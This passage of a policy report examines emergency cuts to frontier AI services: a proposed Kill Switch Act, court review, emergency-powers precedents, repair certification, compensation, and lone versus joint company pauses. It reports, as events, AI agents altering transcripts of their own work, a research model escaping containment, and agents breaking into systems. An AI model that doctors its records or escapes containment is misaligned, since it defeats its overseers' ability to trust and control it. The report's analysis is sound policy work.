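| **Staged return** | The danger comes back, or servers overload | Some users wait longer | None |
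| **Public report** | Officials or companies hide their mistakes | Discloses methods and trade secrets | A report to Congress, with no deadline |

### Reasons, notice and evidence

Written reasons need not take long to prepare. In one page, officials could identify the danger and the models and functions concerned, and explain why a narrower cut would not work. If the danger is a prompt that defeats safeguards, they could leave the prompt out of the public version and give it only to the companies and a judge.

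Customers got very little information in June 2026. Spencer Fane points out that the government imposed and lifted the controls on Fable 5 without notifying the businesses that depended on it or asking their views. The Kill Switch Act would make a company tell users about an order and how it might affect them, but not how long the order is likely to last. A hospital needs that estimate to decide whether to call in extra staff.

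Perez finds that the Act is the only American proposal that requires a company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry when it stops a system. But the requirement does not cover the government's own evidence or the logs of customers and cloud companies, which investigators would need to trace an agent's actions. Perez also recommends keeping essential records where an agent cannot reach them, a sensible precaution after OpenAI's agents altered transcripts of their own work.

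Preserving every record reduces users' privacy. From May to September 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. An emergency order should therefore specify which records to keep, who may read them and when the company must delete them.

### Whether a court can judge in time

Under the Act's timetable, a company might wait a week for an answer to its request for reconsideration, and a three-day cut would end before the answer came. A court might then dismiss a challenge because the order was no longer in force. American courts can still rule on a short-lived order if the government is likely to repeat it against the same company, but Congress could remove the doubt by allowing review after an order has expired. Only the company that received the order can use the Act's appeal procedure, so a hospital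 that lost service would need another legal route.

Judges might lift an order within weeks, as they did recently for offshore wind farms. In December 2025 the Interior Department halted five that were under construction, citing classified findings about national security. Judges let construction resume at all five after three to six weeks. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) cites these rulings as evidence that courts will intervene even when the government invokes national security. The rulings were quick by legal standards, but a cut to AI services might do most of its damage before a similar ruling. A judge might also take longer if attackers were breaking into hospitals that day.

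Companies have some right to see the case against them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington, which would also hear appeals under the Kill Switch Act, held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. But if the decisive evidence is classified, the company may see only the less important evidence.

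Judges often defer to the president about whether an emergency exists. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* cites a March 2026 Brennan Center count in which the Supreme Court sided with Trump in about 80% of cases on emergency powers and other urgent matters. Diamond wants judges to take a "harder look" by holding evidentiary hearings, ordering wider disclosure and checking whether the stated reason is a pretext.

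In an AI case, a judge would also need someone to explain whether several companies' models share a weakness. Courts could choose independent experts and arrange their security clearances before an emergency. Without these experts, the judge would have to rely on the agency that gave the order or the companies that want it lifted.

### The framework the government will not publish

Review is even harder when the standard is secret. Nolan reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration did not plan to publish its voluntary framework for examining powerful models before their release. The public does not know what thresholds the framework uses, which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access. A person familiar with the White House briefing for AI companies told Nolan that even the companies had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".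 In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

There is a case for keeping some of this secret, because a published hacking test could give attackers ideas and developers could train their models to score well on it. Neither reason justifies hiding who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the job, so that people can see and question its decisions.

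The framework governs releases, not cuts to existing services, but officials could use its tests to justify a cut. A company outside the small group at the briefing would then struggle to show that it had been treated differently from a rival. In August, five senators asked the administration how a company can challenge a restriction on its model. An independent judge or inspector should at least be able to compare the secret test results for every company covered by a cut.

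### Emergencies that outlast their cause

American law already has an automatic expiry rule for national emergencies, and it has worked badly. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a short notice and sending it to Congress.

Presidents have renewed many emergencies for decades. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. President Trump renewed the emergency for another year in November 2025 because, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the two countries were still carrying out agreements from 1981.

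About 50 national emergencies are now in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48, while The Fulcrum puts it above 50. Little (2025) counted about 40 in January 2025, when Trump began his second term. Trump declared another in August 2026 over foreign equipment in the power grid.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists an emergency close to AI regulation, which President George W. Bush declared in August 2001 to keep export controls working after the law behind them had lapsed. Congress passed a lasting replacement for that law in 2018, and Commerce used the replacement against Anthropic in 2026. Trump still renewed the emergency in August 2025.

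An emergency can also be extended to cover new subjects. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 in September 2026, the 25th consecutive year of renewal. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, said presidents had used the related sanctions powers on problems nobody had in mind when the powers were written, such as Venezuela and fentanyl. Wood said the renewals continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

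Congress was supposed to prevent this. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes unconstitutional. Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end, but Truthout notes that earlier reports found no sign that it had done so properly.

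The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin describe many emergency powers as "near-blank checks" for the president (Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). After the midterm elections, Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) urged Congress to start limiting these powers. One bill would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). Trump would probably veto the bill. Lawfare's *Emergency Powers Reform Advances* also reports that an earlier version exempted the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, one of the laws a president might use to order cuts to AI services.

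Thirty days would in any case be far too long for a general suspension of AI services. At the hypothetical $2 billion a day used earlier, it would cost $60 billion. A better rule might let the agency order a cut for 24 hours and require a judge's approval for each further 72 hours. To get an extension, the agency would have to produce new evidence that the danger continued, report on progress with a fix, and explain why a narrower cut would not be enough.

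Attackers who knew the time limit could wait for the cut to end, so officials would need to install a fix or block the attackers' accounts before services returned.

A president could also avoid a strict new AI law by using an older, looser one. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment proposes that courts refuse to read new powers into a broad emergency statute when a more specific law already covers the action. If judges adopted that rule, an AI law with a 24-hour limit would be much harder to bypass.

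### Who certifies that it is safe to return

The company making a repair knows the most about it but also has the strongest reason to declare it finished. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation checked Anthropic's new classifier and called it "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane. That outside check was useful, but Commerce also held the power to restore access, and nobody had published the standard the classifier had to meet.

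How a repair is certified depends on what caused the emergency. If the cause was a dangerous prompt, testers can try it and many variations. If a model escaped, investigators have to account for its copies, which takes longer, and they may never be certain they have found them all. The official who ordered the cut may be too cautious about ending it, since they will take the blame if the danger returns. An independent evaluator could therefore certify the repair, and a judge could settle any dispute. The evaluator should not depend on any company in the cut for its income.

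Certifiers in different countries may also disagree. In November 2020, US regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, 20 months after grounding it. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. A frontier model could return in one country while still suspended in another.

If companies return one by one, the first to meet the conditions may win customers from those still closed. That rewards a fast repair, but it also encourages companies to cut corners and lobby the certifier. Making everyone return together removes this incentive, but it keeps companies closed after they are ready and gives the slowest little reason to hurry. Suppose four companies of equal size are ready after 6, 12, 24 and 120 hours. They lose 162 hours of service in total if they return separately, and 480 if they all wait for the slowest.

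A compromise would let each company serve its existing customers as soon as it was ready, starting with hospitals and other critical users, but keep new sign-ups closed at all four for the first three days. Companies that reopened early could then gain few customers from the others and would face less demand on their servers. Each could restore a tenth of its traffic, watch for renewed attacks, and then restore the rest. The government should set these rules, because an agreement among the companies on when to reopen would create another competition problem.

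### Who pays for the cut

The Kill Switch Act provides no compensation, and the US Constitution probably would not require it. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to work more useful to the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the owners compensation, because it had not taken over the mines or used them itself. An AI company that had to suspend its service would face much the same argument. The company would have a stronger claim if the government took over its chips to run models for hospitals.

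Congress could still choose to compensate companies. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for healthy birds that it orders killed to contain bird flu, but generally not for birds that the disease has already killed, so farmers have a reason to report outbreaks early. A similar scheme for AI could compensate companies that had no incident but had to shut down because a rival's model was dangerous. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so even partial compensation would be expensive. Making the company that caused the emergency pay the whole bill would be fairer to taxpayers, but might tempt that company to hide the problem. Congress could cap the amount owed by a company that reported promptly.

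Customers mostly have to rely on their contracts. Under US law, a government order often excuses a company from providing a promised service, unless the contract provides otherwise or the company's own fault led to the order. Spencer Fane advises customers to negotiate terms for a government-directed suspension, including lower fees, extra time for work that depends on the model, and help with moving to another provider. It also recommends agreeing in advance who pays if a model causes harm on its own. Lower fees alone would cover little of a customer's loss. A hospital that pays $50,000 a month would recover about $1,670 in fees for a one-day outage, even if the outage cost it $200,000 in delayed work.

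A company that fears customers' lawsuits may hesitate to obey an order. The Defense Production Act gives companies that follow its orders immunity from such lawsuits, but the Kill Switch Act does not. Congress could add immunity for whatever the order required, provided the company carried out the cut with reasonable care. The company should remain liable for the harm that made the order necessary, and for careless mistakes such as cutting off a hospital that the order exempted.

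### Blame for acting too late

An official who orders a needless cut will probably face angry companies and users the same day. If an official waits too long, victims may never learn that an earlier cut could have helped them. Perez finds that rules on stopping AI rarely specify who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

Victims would have little chance of winning damages from the US government, because the law generally protects it from claims over policy judgements. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court used this protection to reject claims over how regulators had approved an airliner that later had a fatal fire on board. Without some protection, officials might order cuts just to avoid being sued. But the protection means that investigators and Congress, rather than courts, usually have to hold officials to account.

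Perez proposes that the EU's AI Act require authorities to evaluate a high-risk AI system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline when a business that uses the system provides credible evidence. In an emergency, the deadline would have to be within hours. If an official then refused to act, a hospital that had reported an attack would have a dated record of the refusal.

Company directors have less protection. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing shareholders pursue claims that the board had failed to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Directors who ignored repeated warnings about an escaped model could face a similar case. Evidence of such warnings would most likely come from employees. California and Connecticut forbid frontier companies from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but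 New York's RAISE Act has no such rule.

Hospitals, banks and utilities could also share the blame if they had no backup. Perez proposes legally requiring them to maintain a minimum level of essential services, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, during an AI interruption.

After any cut, someone other than the official who ordered it should publish an account of what happened. Under the Kill Switch Act as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would report on their own decision. The report would not have to estimate the losses the cut caused or the harm it prevented, and the Act exempts companies' confidential submissions from public records laws. A better model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes independently of the aviation regulator. Establishing the cause of an AI emergency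 could take months, but an initial account within 30 days would help officials prepare for the next one.

### When no official gave the order

A company that cuts its own service needs no outside approval and may not have to explain the cut to the public. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back some of its training of Mythos Preview in February 2026 and froze certain training environments in April, but disclosed neither step until the end of August. Both steps concerned the company's own development work, so customers lost no service. A hidden cut to a service would be worse, because a hospital might mistake deliberate throttling for a technical fault and waste hours looking for the fault.

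OpenAI was more open in August, when it announced that it had paused some internal work with its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability. In both cases the company decided for itself what to disclose.

Customers can sue if a voluntary cut breaks their contracts, and the company would find the cut harder to excuse without a government order. Shareholders can question the board, though American courts usually respect a careful decision made in good faith. State attorneys general can act if the company misleads its customers. None of these routes gives the public a prompt explanation, and members of the public who are not customers may have no claim.

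The voluntary White House Accord recommends that companies have external auditors and board committees. These could review such a cutback afterwards, but the accord does not ask them to. If several companies cut back together, each would answer to its own board and auditor, and nobody would examine the combined effect on hospitals or competition.

Companies could fill part of this gap by promising to publish, within hours of any emergency cut, who made the decision, what danger they saw, which users lost service and what would end the cut. A shared auditor could then publish a single review of all the companies' decisions, including any company's refusal to join. A short time limit would also help. To extend a cut beyond a few days, the companies would have to persuade a public authority to order it.

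## How a coordinated cut compares with one company pausing alone

No group of frontier AI companies has yet cut back together, so most of the evidence on voluntary stops comes from companies that acted alone. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their work several times for safety reasons. In every case they stopped development or held back a release, and customers kept the products they already had. These pauses help show what a company gives up by stopping, but not where its customers would go if it switched off a service.

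### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

On 7 August, OpenAI suspended internal work with its unreleased Astra model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reported. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited concerns about the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The stricter rules caused significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring increased the computing power used for the inference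 it covered by an estimated 20%.

All of that was internal work. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, which proved so popular that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to preserve capacity for existing subscribers. The company limited this service because it was short of computing power, not for safety reasons.

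OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had reached an outside chatbot. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one. ChatGPT and the public API kept working normally, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt did not remove any existing product.

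Anthropic's earliest known steps, a training rollback in February and a freeze in April that it disclosed on 31 August, affected only development. It also held back the release of Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was to last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the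 release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect model weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and existing models stayed on sale. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's 26 October filing to go public, in which the company told investors that it had put off a pretraining run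 "for more than a month". A false statement in that filing would expose it to lawsuits.

Investors did not seem to regard the delay as costly. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that close. By contrast, customers would notice a real cut in services within minutes, so a company could not claim to be making a sacrifice while operating as usual.

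### What the six-week delay achieves

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

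The main assumption is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff, helped by its existing AI models, can keep improving their methods while the big training run is on hold, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

Anthropic's other measure, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this rule throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with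 a 60-day one. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They are also very uncertain, and the group thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to consider six weeks a large gain. But moderate errors would not raise the estimates to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing. The time also matters more if the danger is near. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

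### Why a company may refuse to go first

Anthropic made the best-known argument against one company pausing development alone. In its June essay, which Felstead quotes, the company wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up as a result, everyone might be less safe. Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

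In this invented example, companies A and B sell similar models that carry the same danger. A company that pauses loses 2 units, and if it pauses alone, it also loses 4 units of business to the other. If neither pauses, each can expect 5 units of harm from an eventual disaster. If only one pauses, each still expects 4 units of harm because the other company keeps operating. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

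| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | −2, −2 | −10, 0 |
| **A continues** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

A does better by continuing, whether or not B pauses. If B pauses, A gets 0 instead of −2, and if B continues, A gets −5 instead of −10. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get −5, which is worse than the −2 each would get if both paused.

The companies' choices change if they expect more harm. Let *h* be the harm each expects if neither pauses. If B pauses, A gets 4 − 0.8*h* by continuing and −2 by pausing, so A prefers to join the pause when *h* exceeds 7.5. If B continues, A gets −*h* by continuing and −6 − 0.8*h* by pausing, so A prefers to pause alone only when *h* exceeds 30.

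Between 7.5 and 30, each company would pause if it were sure the other would too, but neither wants to pause alone. An agreement, an auditor's alert or a government order could provide that assurance, and both companies would then have reason to comply. Below 7.5, each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so a joint pause would need inspections and penalties. Anthropic's June promise to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same suggests that it saw itself as between 7.5 and 30.

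A more elaborate model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute also has such a range, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. It describes a two-player race to develop AI and includes the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one of its four outcomes, both players would rather pause but fear that the other will not. In another, the leader pauses and the other player speeds up to overtake. The room for an agreement shrinks as the winner's advantage grows.

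Neither model explains why OpenAI paused alone twice in two months. The most likely reason is that the danger was in its own AI models. If all the harm in the example came from A's model, a pause by A would prevent all of it, and A would gain by pausing alone if *h* were above 6, rather than 30. OpenAI also had to consider lawsuits and its reputation, which another break-in by its own agents would damage much more than one by a rival's.

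### Did the companies that paused lose their lead?

Events in 2026 only partly support Anthropic's argument. The best evidence for it is Amodei's account of the Mythos delay, in which four months of waiting used up much of a lead of several months. Yet when the US government restricted Mythos 5 in June, an official still described rival models as less capable, so the delay apparently narrowed Anthropic's lead without a rival overtaking it. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and still launched a major model within weeks.

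Rivals did not slow down in response. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. In September, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary joint pause, Siddiqui reports, but agreement with competitors looked difficult. No company has tried pausing alone for a year, which would be a much harder test than the pauses so far.

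Chinese companies might not overtake American ones that slowed down, though many people assume they would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not follow the American ones so closely. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, copy proven methods and buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old. If American companies held their new models back for six more months, Chinese developers would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it.

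These estimates rest on scarce data about how much Chinese companies gain from American models. They also assume that the whole American industry slows down. If only Anthropic held back its models, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's. The article therefore supports a joint slowdown more strongly than one by a single company. It does not cover cuts to existing services.

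### Where the customers of a closed service would go

For services, the worry about rivals becomes a question about customers. Let *m* be the company's share of all frontier AI use and *d* the share of its demand that moves to rivals when it suspends service. Total use then falls by

*m* × (1 − *d*)

If a company with 40% of the market suspends its service and its customers take 80% of their demand elsewhere, total use falls by 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, a fifth of the reduction the public might have expected. The company still loses all its sales for as long as the suspension lasts. If it only throttles its service, the reduction is 8% multiplied by the share of service it withdraws.

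The calculation assumes that rivals can serve everyone who switches to them. In the example, their combined use would have to grow from 60% of the market to 92%, an increase of more than half. Growth of that size within a day is doubtful, given that OpenAI could not accept new Pro subscribers in early September. If the rivals could grow by only a fifth, they would absorb 12% of the market's use, and the net reduction would be 28%. This larger reduction could still do harm, because the rivals' servers could fail under the extra load and disrupt service for hospitals along with everyone else.

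A joint cut leaves customers with fewer alternative providers than one company pausing alone. Suppose companies with 90% of the market suspend service and the remaining providers, including open-weight and foreign ones, can double their output. They absorb another 10% of the market's use, so total use falls by 80%.

| Invented example | Use suspended | Use that moves elsewhere | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
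| One company with 40%, rivals have ample capacity | 40% | 32% | **8%** |
| The same company, rivals can grow by a fifth | 40% | 12% | **28%** |
| Companies with 90%, the others can double | 90% | 10% | **80%** |
| Every provider | 100% | 0% | **100%** |

Nobody has measured *d* for frontier AI. The outages of 3 September do not provide an estimate, because several services failed at once and the companies did not publish how many users moved between them. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, much of the demand went to its own older models. The value probably differs a great deal between a person chatting, who can open another website immediately, and a bank whose software has passed months of tests with one model.

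When one company pauses alone, the share of demand that moves to other providers may be highest among attackers. A criminal group doesn't need procurement approval and can switch models by changing an address and a key. If 95% of attackers' demand moves, a company with 40% of the market reduces attacks by only 2% by pausing alone.

The case for a joint cut is also weaker because attackers could use providers outside it. Attackers might account for 1% of all use, so those providers could serve all of them while turning away millions of ordinary customers. Total use would fall by 80%, but attacks might fall very little. Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security Technology, made a similar objection to OpenAI's August pause, telling Infosecurity Magazine that open-weight models already had similar abilities and that limiting legitimate customers only made defence harder. The pause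 was internal, so his objection applies better to a cut in services.

If one company pauses alone, an attacker can switch to a rival's model that is about as good, but if all the leading companies cut back together, the attacker has to use a model that may be months behind, and some attacks will fail as a result. The benefit of a joint cut therefore depends on how much worse the models outside it are at the attacker's task when the emergency begins, and it shrinks as those models catch up.

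### When one company is enough

If the danger is in a single company's model, that company can remove the danger alone. Suspending Claude or Gemini in September 2026 would have done nothing about the research model that escaped OpenAI's network restrictions. Leaving rivals open also lets customers switch to them. A high value of *d* is therefore an advantage here, although it makes a lone cut useless against mass misuse. If a model has started to give dangerous medical advice, for example, its developer should want users to move to a safer one.

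A company acting alone can also move quickly. It needs no agreement with its rivals, so it avoids the competition-law problem, and it needs no order from a government that may be slow or hostile. But it can still respond slowly. TechSpot reports that in September OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to end the run.

A joint cut would usually take longer to arrange than a lone one, but it can still prevent more attacks if the emergency lasts long enough. Suppose one company can act at once and reduce attacks by 8%, while a joint cut takes ten hours to arrange and reduces them by 80%. After *T* hours, the lone cut has prevented 0.08 × *T* hours' worth of attacks and the joint cut has prevented 0.8 × (*T* − 10). The joint cut therefore prevents more if the emergency lasts longer than about 11 hours. The company that finds the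 danger can also cut first and let the others follow.

The last argument for acting alone is that others may copy a good example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". For example, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies often become interested in it.

The best evidence for this is the promise to admit outside evaluators, which Altman matched the day Anthropic made it, as Perez notes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both commitments but thinks neither company has fully kept its own. Mowshowitz also doubts the wider strategy, since Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, which encourages them to race too.

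A company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by switching off its main product. No company is known to have suspended a service because a rival did. Relying on one company's example alone in an emergency would therefore be unwise, although a company that suspended its service first would give the others one less excuse to keep theirs running.

When OpenAI paused work on Astra, John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the companies had warned everyone about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not put them in place themselves. A company that decides alone when to stop can also decide not to, and a joint arrangement with an outside trigger would make that harder.

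### What can go wrong when everyone stops together

A mistaken cut is a nuisance for most customers when they can switch to another company, but a coordinated cut leaves them with no close substitute. Suppose each of four companies has one serious false alarm a year. If they act separately, a customer of one company loses service once a year and can use another. If any company's alarm stops all four, the customer loses all frontier AI service four times a year. Requiring a second company to confirm the alarm would prevent most of these mistaken stops, but it would also delay cuts in real emergencies.

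A shared stop signal is also a target for attackers, because anyone who forged it could cut AI services across the whole industry, perhaps to deprive security teams of them just before an attack. Separate systems are harder to abuse because an intruder has to defeat each one. Companies should therefore receive the alert through a common channel but verify it and make the cut with their own tools.

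A struggling company might welcome a joint cut that stops its rivals' growth, and all the companies involved might use one to raise prices or save computing power for training. A company pausing alone creates no such risk of collusion. Providers outside a joint cut could also win customers permanently. ChinaTalk argues that if the United States slowed development, the revenue American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. That is less reassuring for a sudden suspension, when customers need a replacement the same day and will take whatever works.

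These risks are reasons to keep joint cuts rare, short and as narrow as the danger allows. In several of the emergencies below, one company should act first, and the rest should join only if tests show that their models are affected.

| Emergency | Response that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **A model escapes or misbehaves inside one company** | That company stops its own runs; public services stay open | Cutting rivals' services would not reach the model |
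| **A jailbreak works on only one company's model** | That company disables the function or suspends the model | Customers can move safely to a rival |
| **Several companies' models share a weakness** | The company that finds it cuts first; each affected rival follows | Attackers would otherwise move to the next vulnerable model |
| **Mass attacks use an unidentified commercial model** | A short joint cut, with verified defenders exempt | Nobody can tell which company should stop |
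| **Criminals switch freely between similar models** | A joint cut of the function they use, including at cloud sellers | A lone cut might reduce attacks by only a few percent |
| **Attacks run on an open-weight or stolen model** | Action against the machines it runs on; commercial services stay open | A cut would take tools from defenders and leave attackers theirs |
| **An unreleased model proves dangerously capable** | Its developer delays release; rivals test their own new models | Existing services are not the source of the danger |
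| **AI research outruns safety work across the industry** | A joint slowdown of development | A lone pause buys little time, and cutting public services would not stop internal research |
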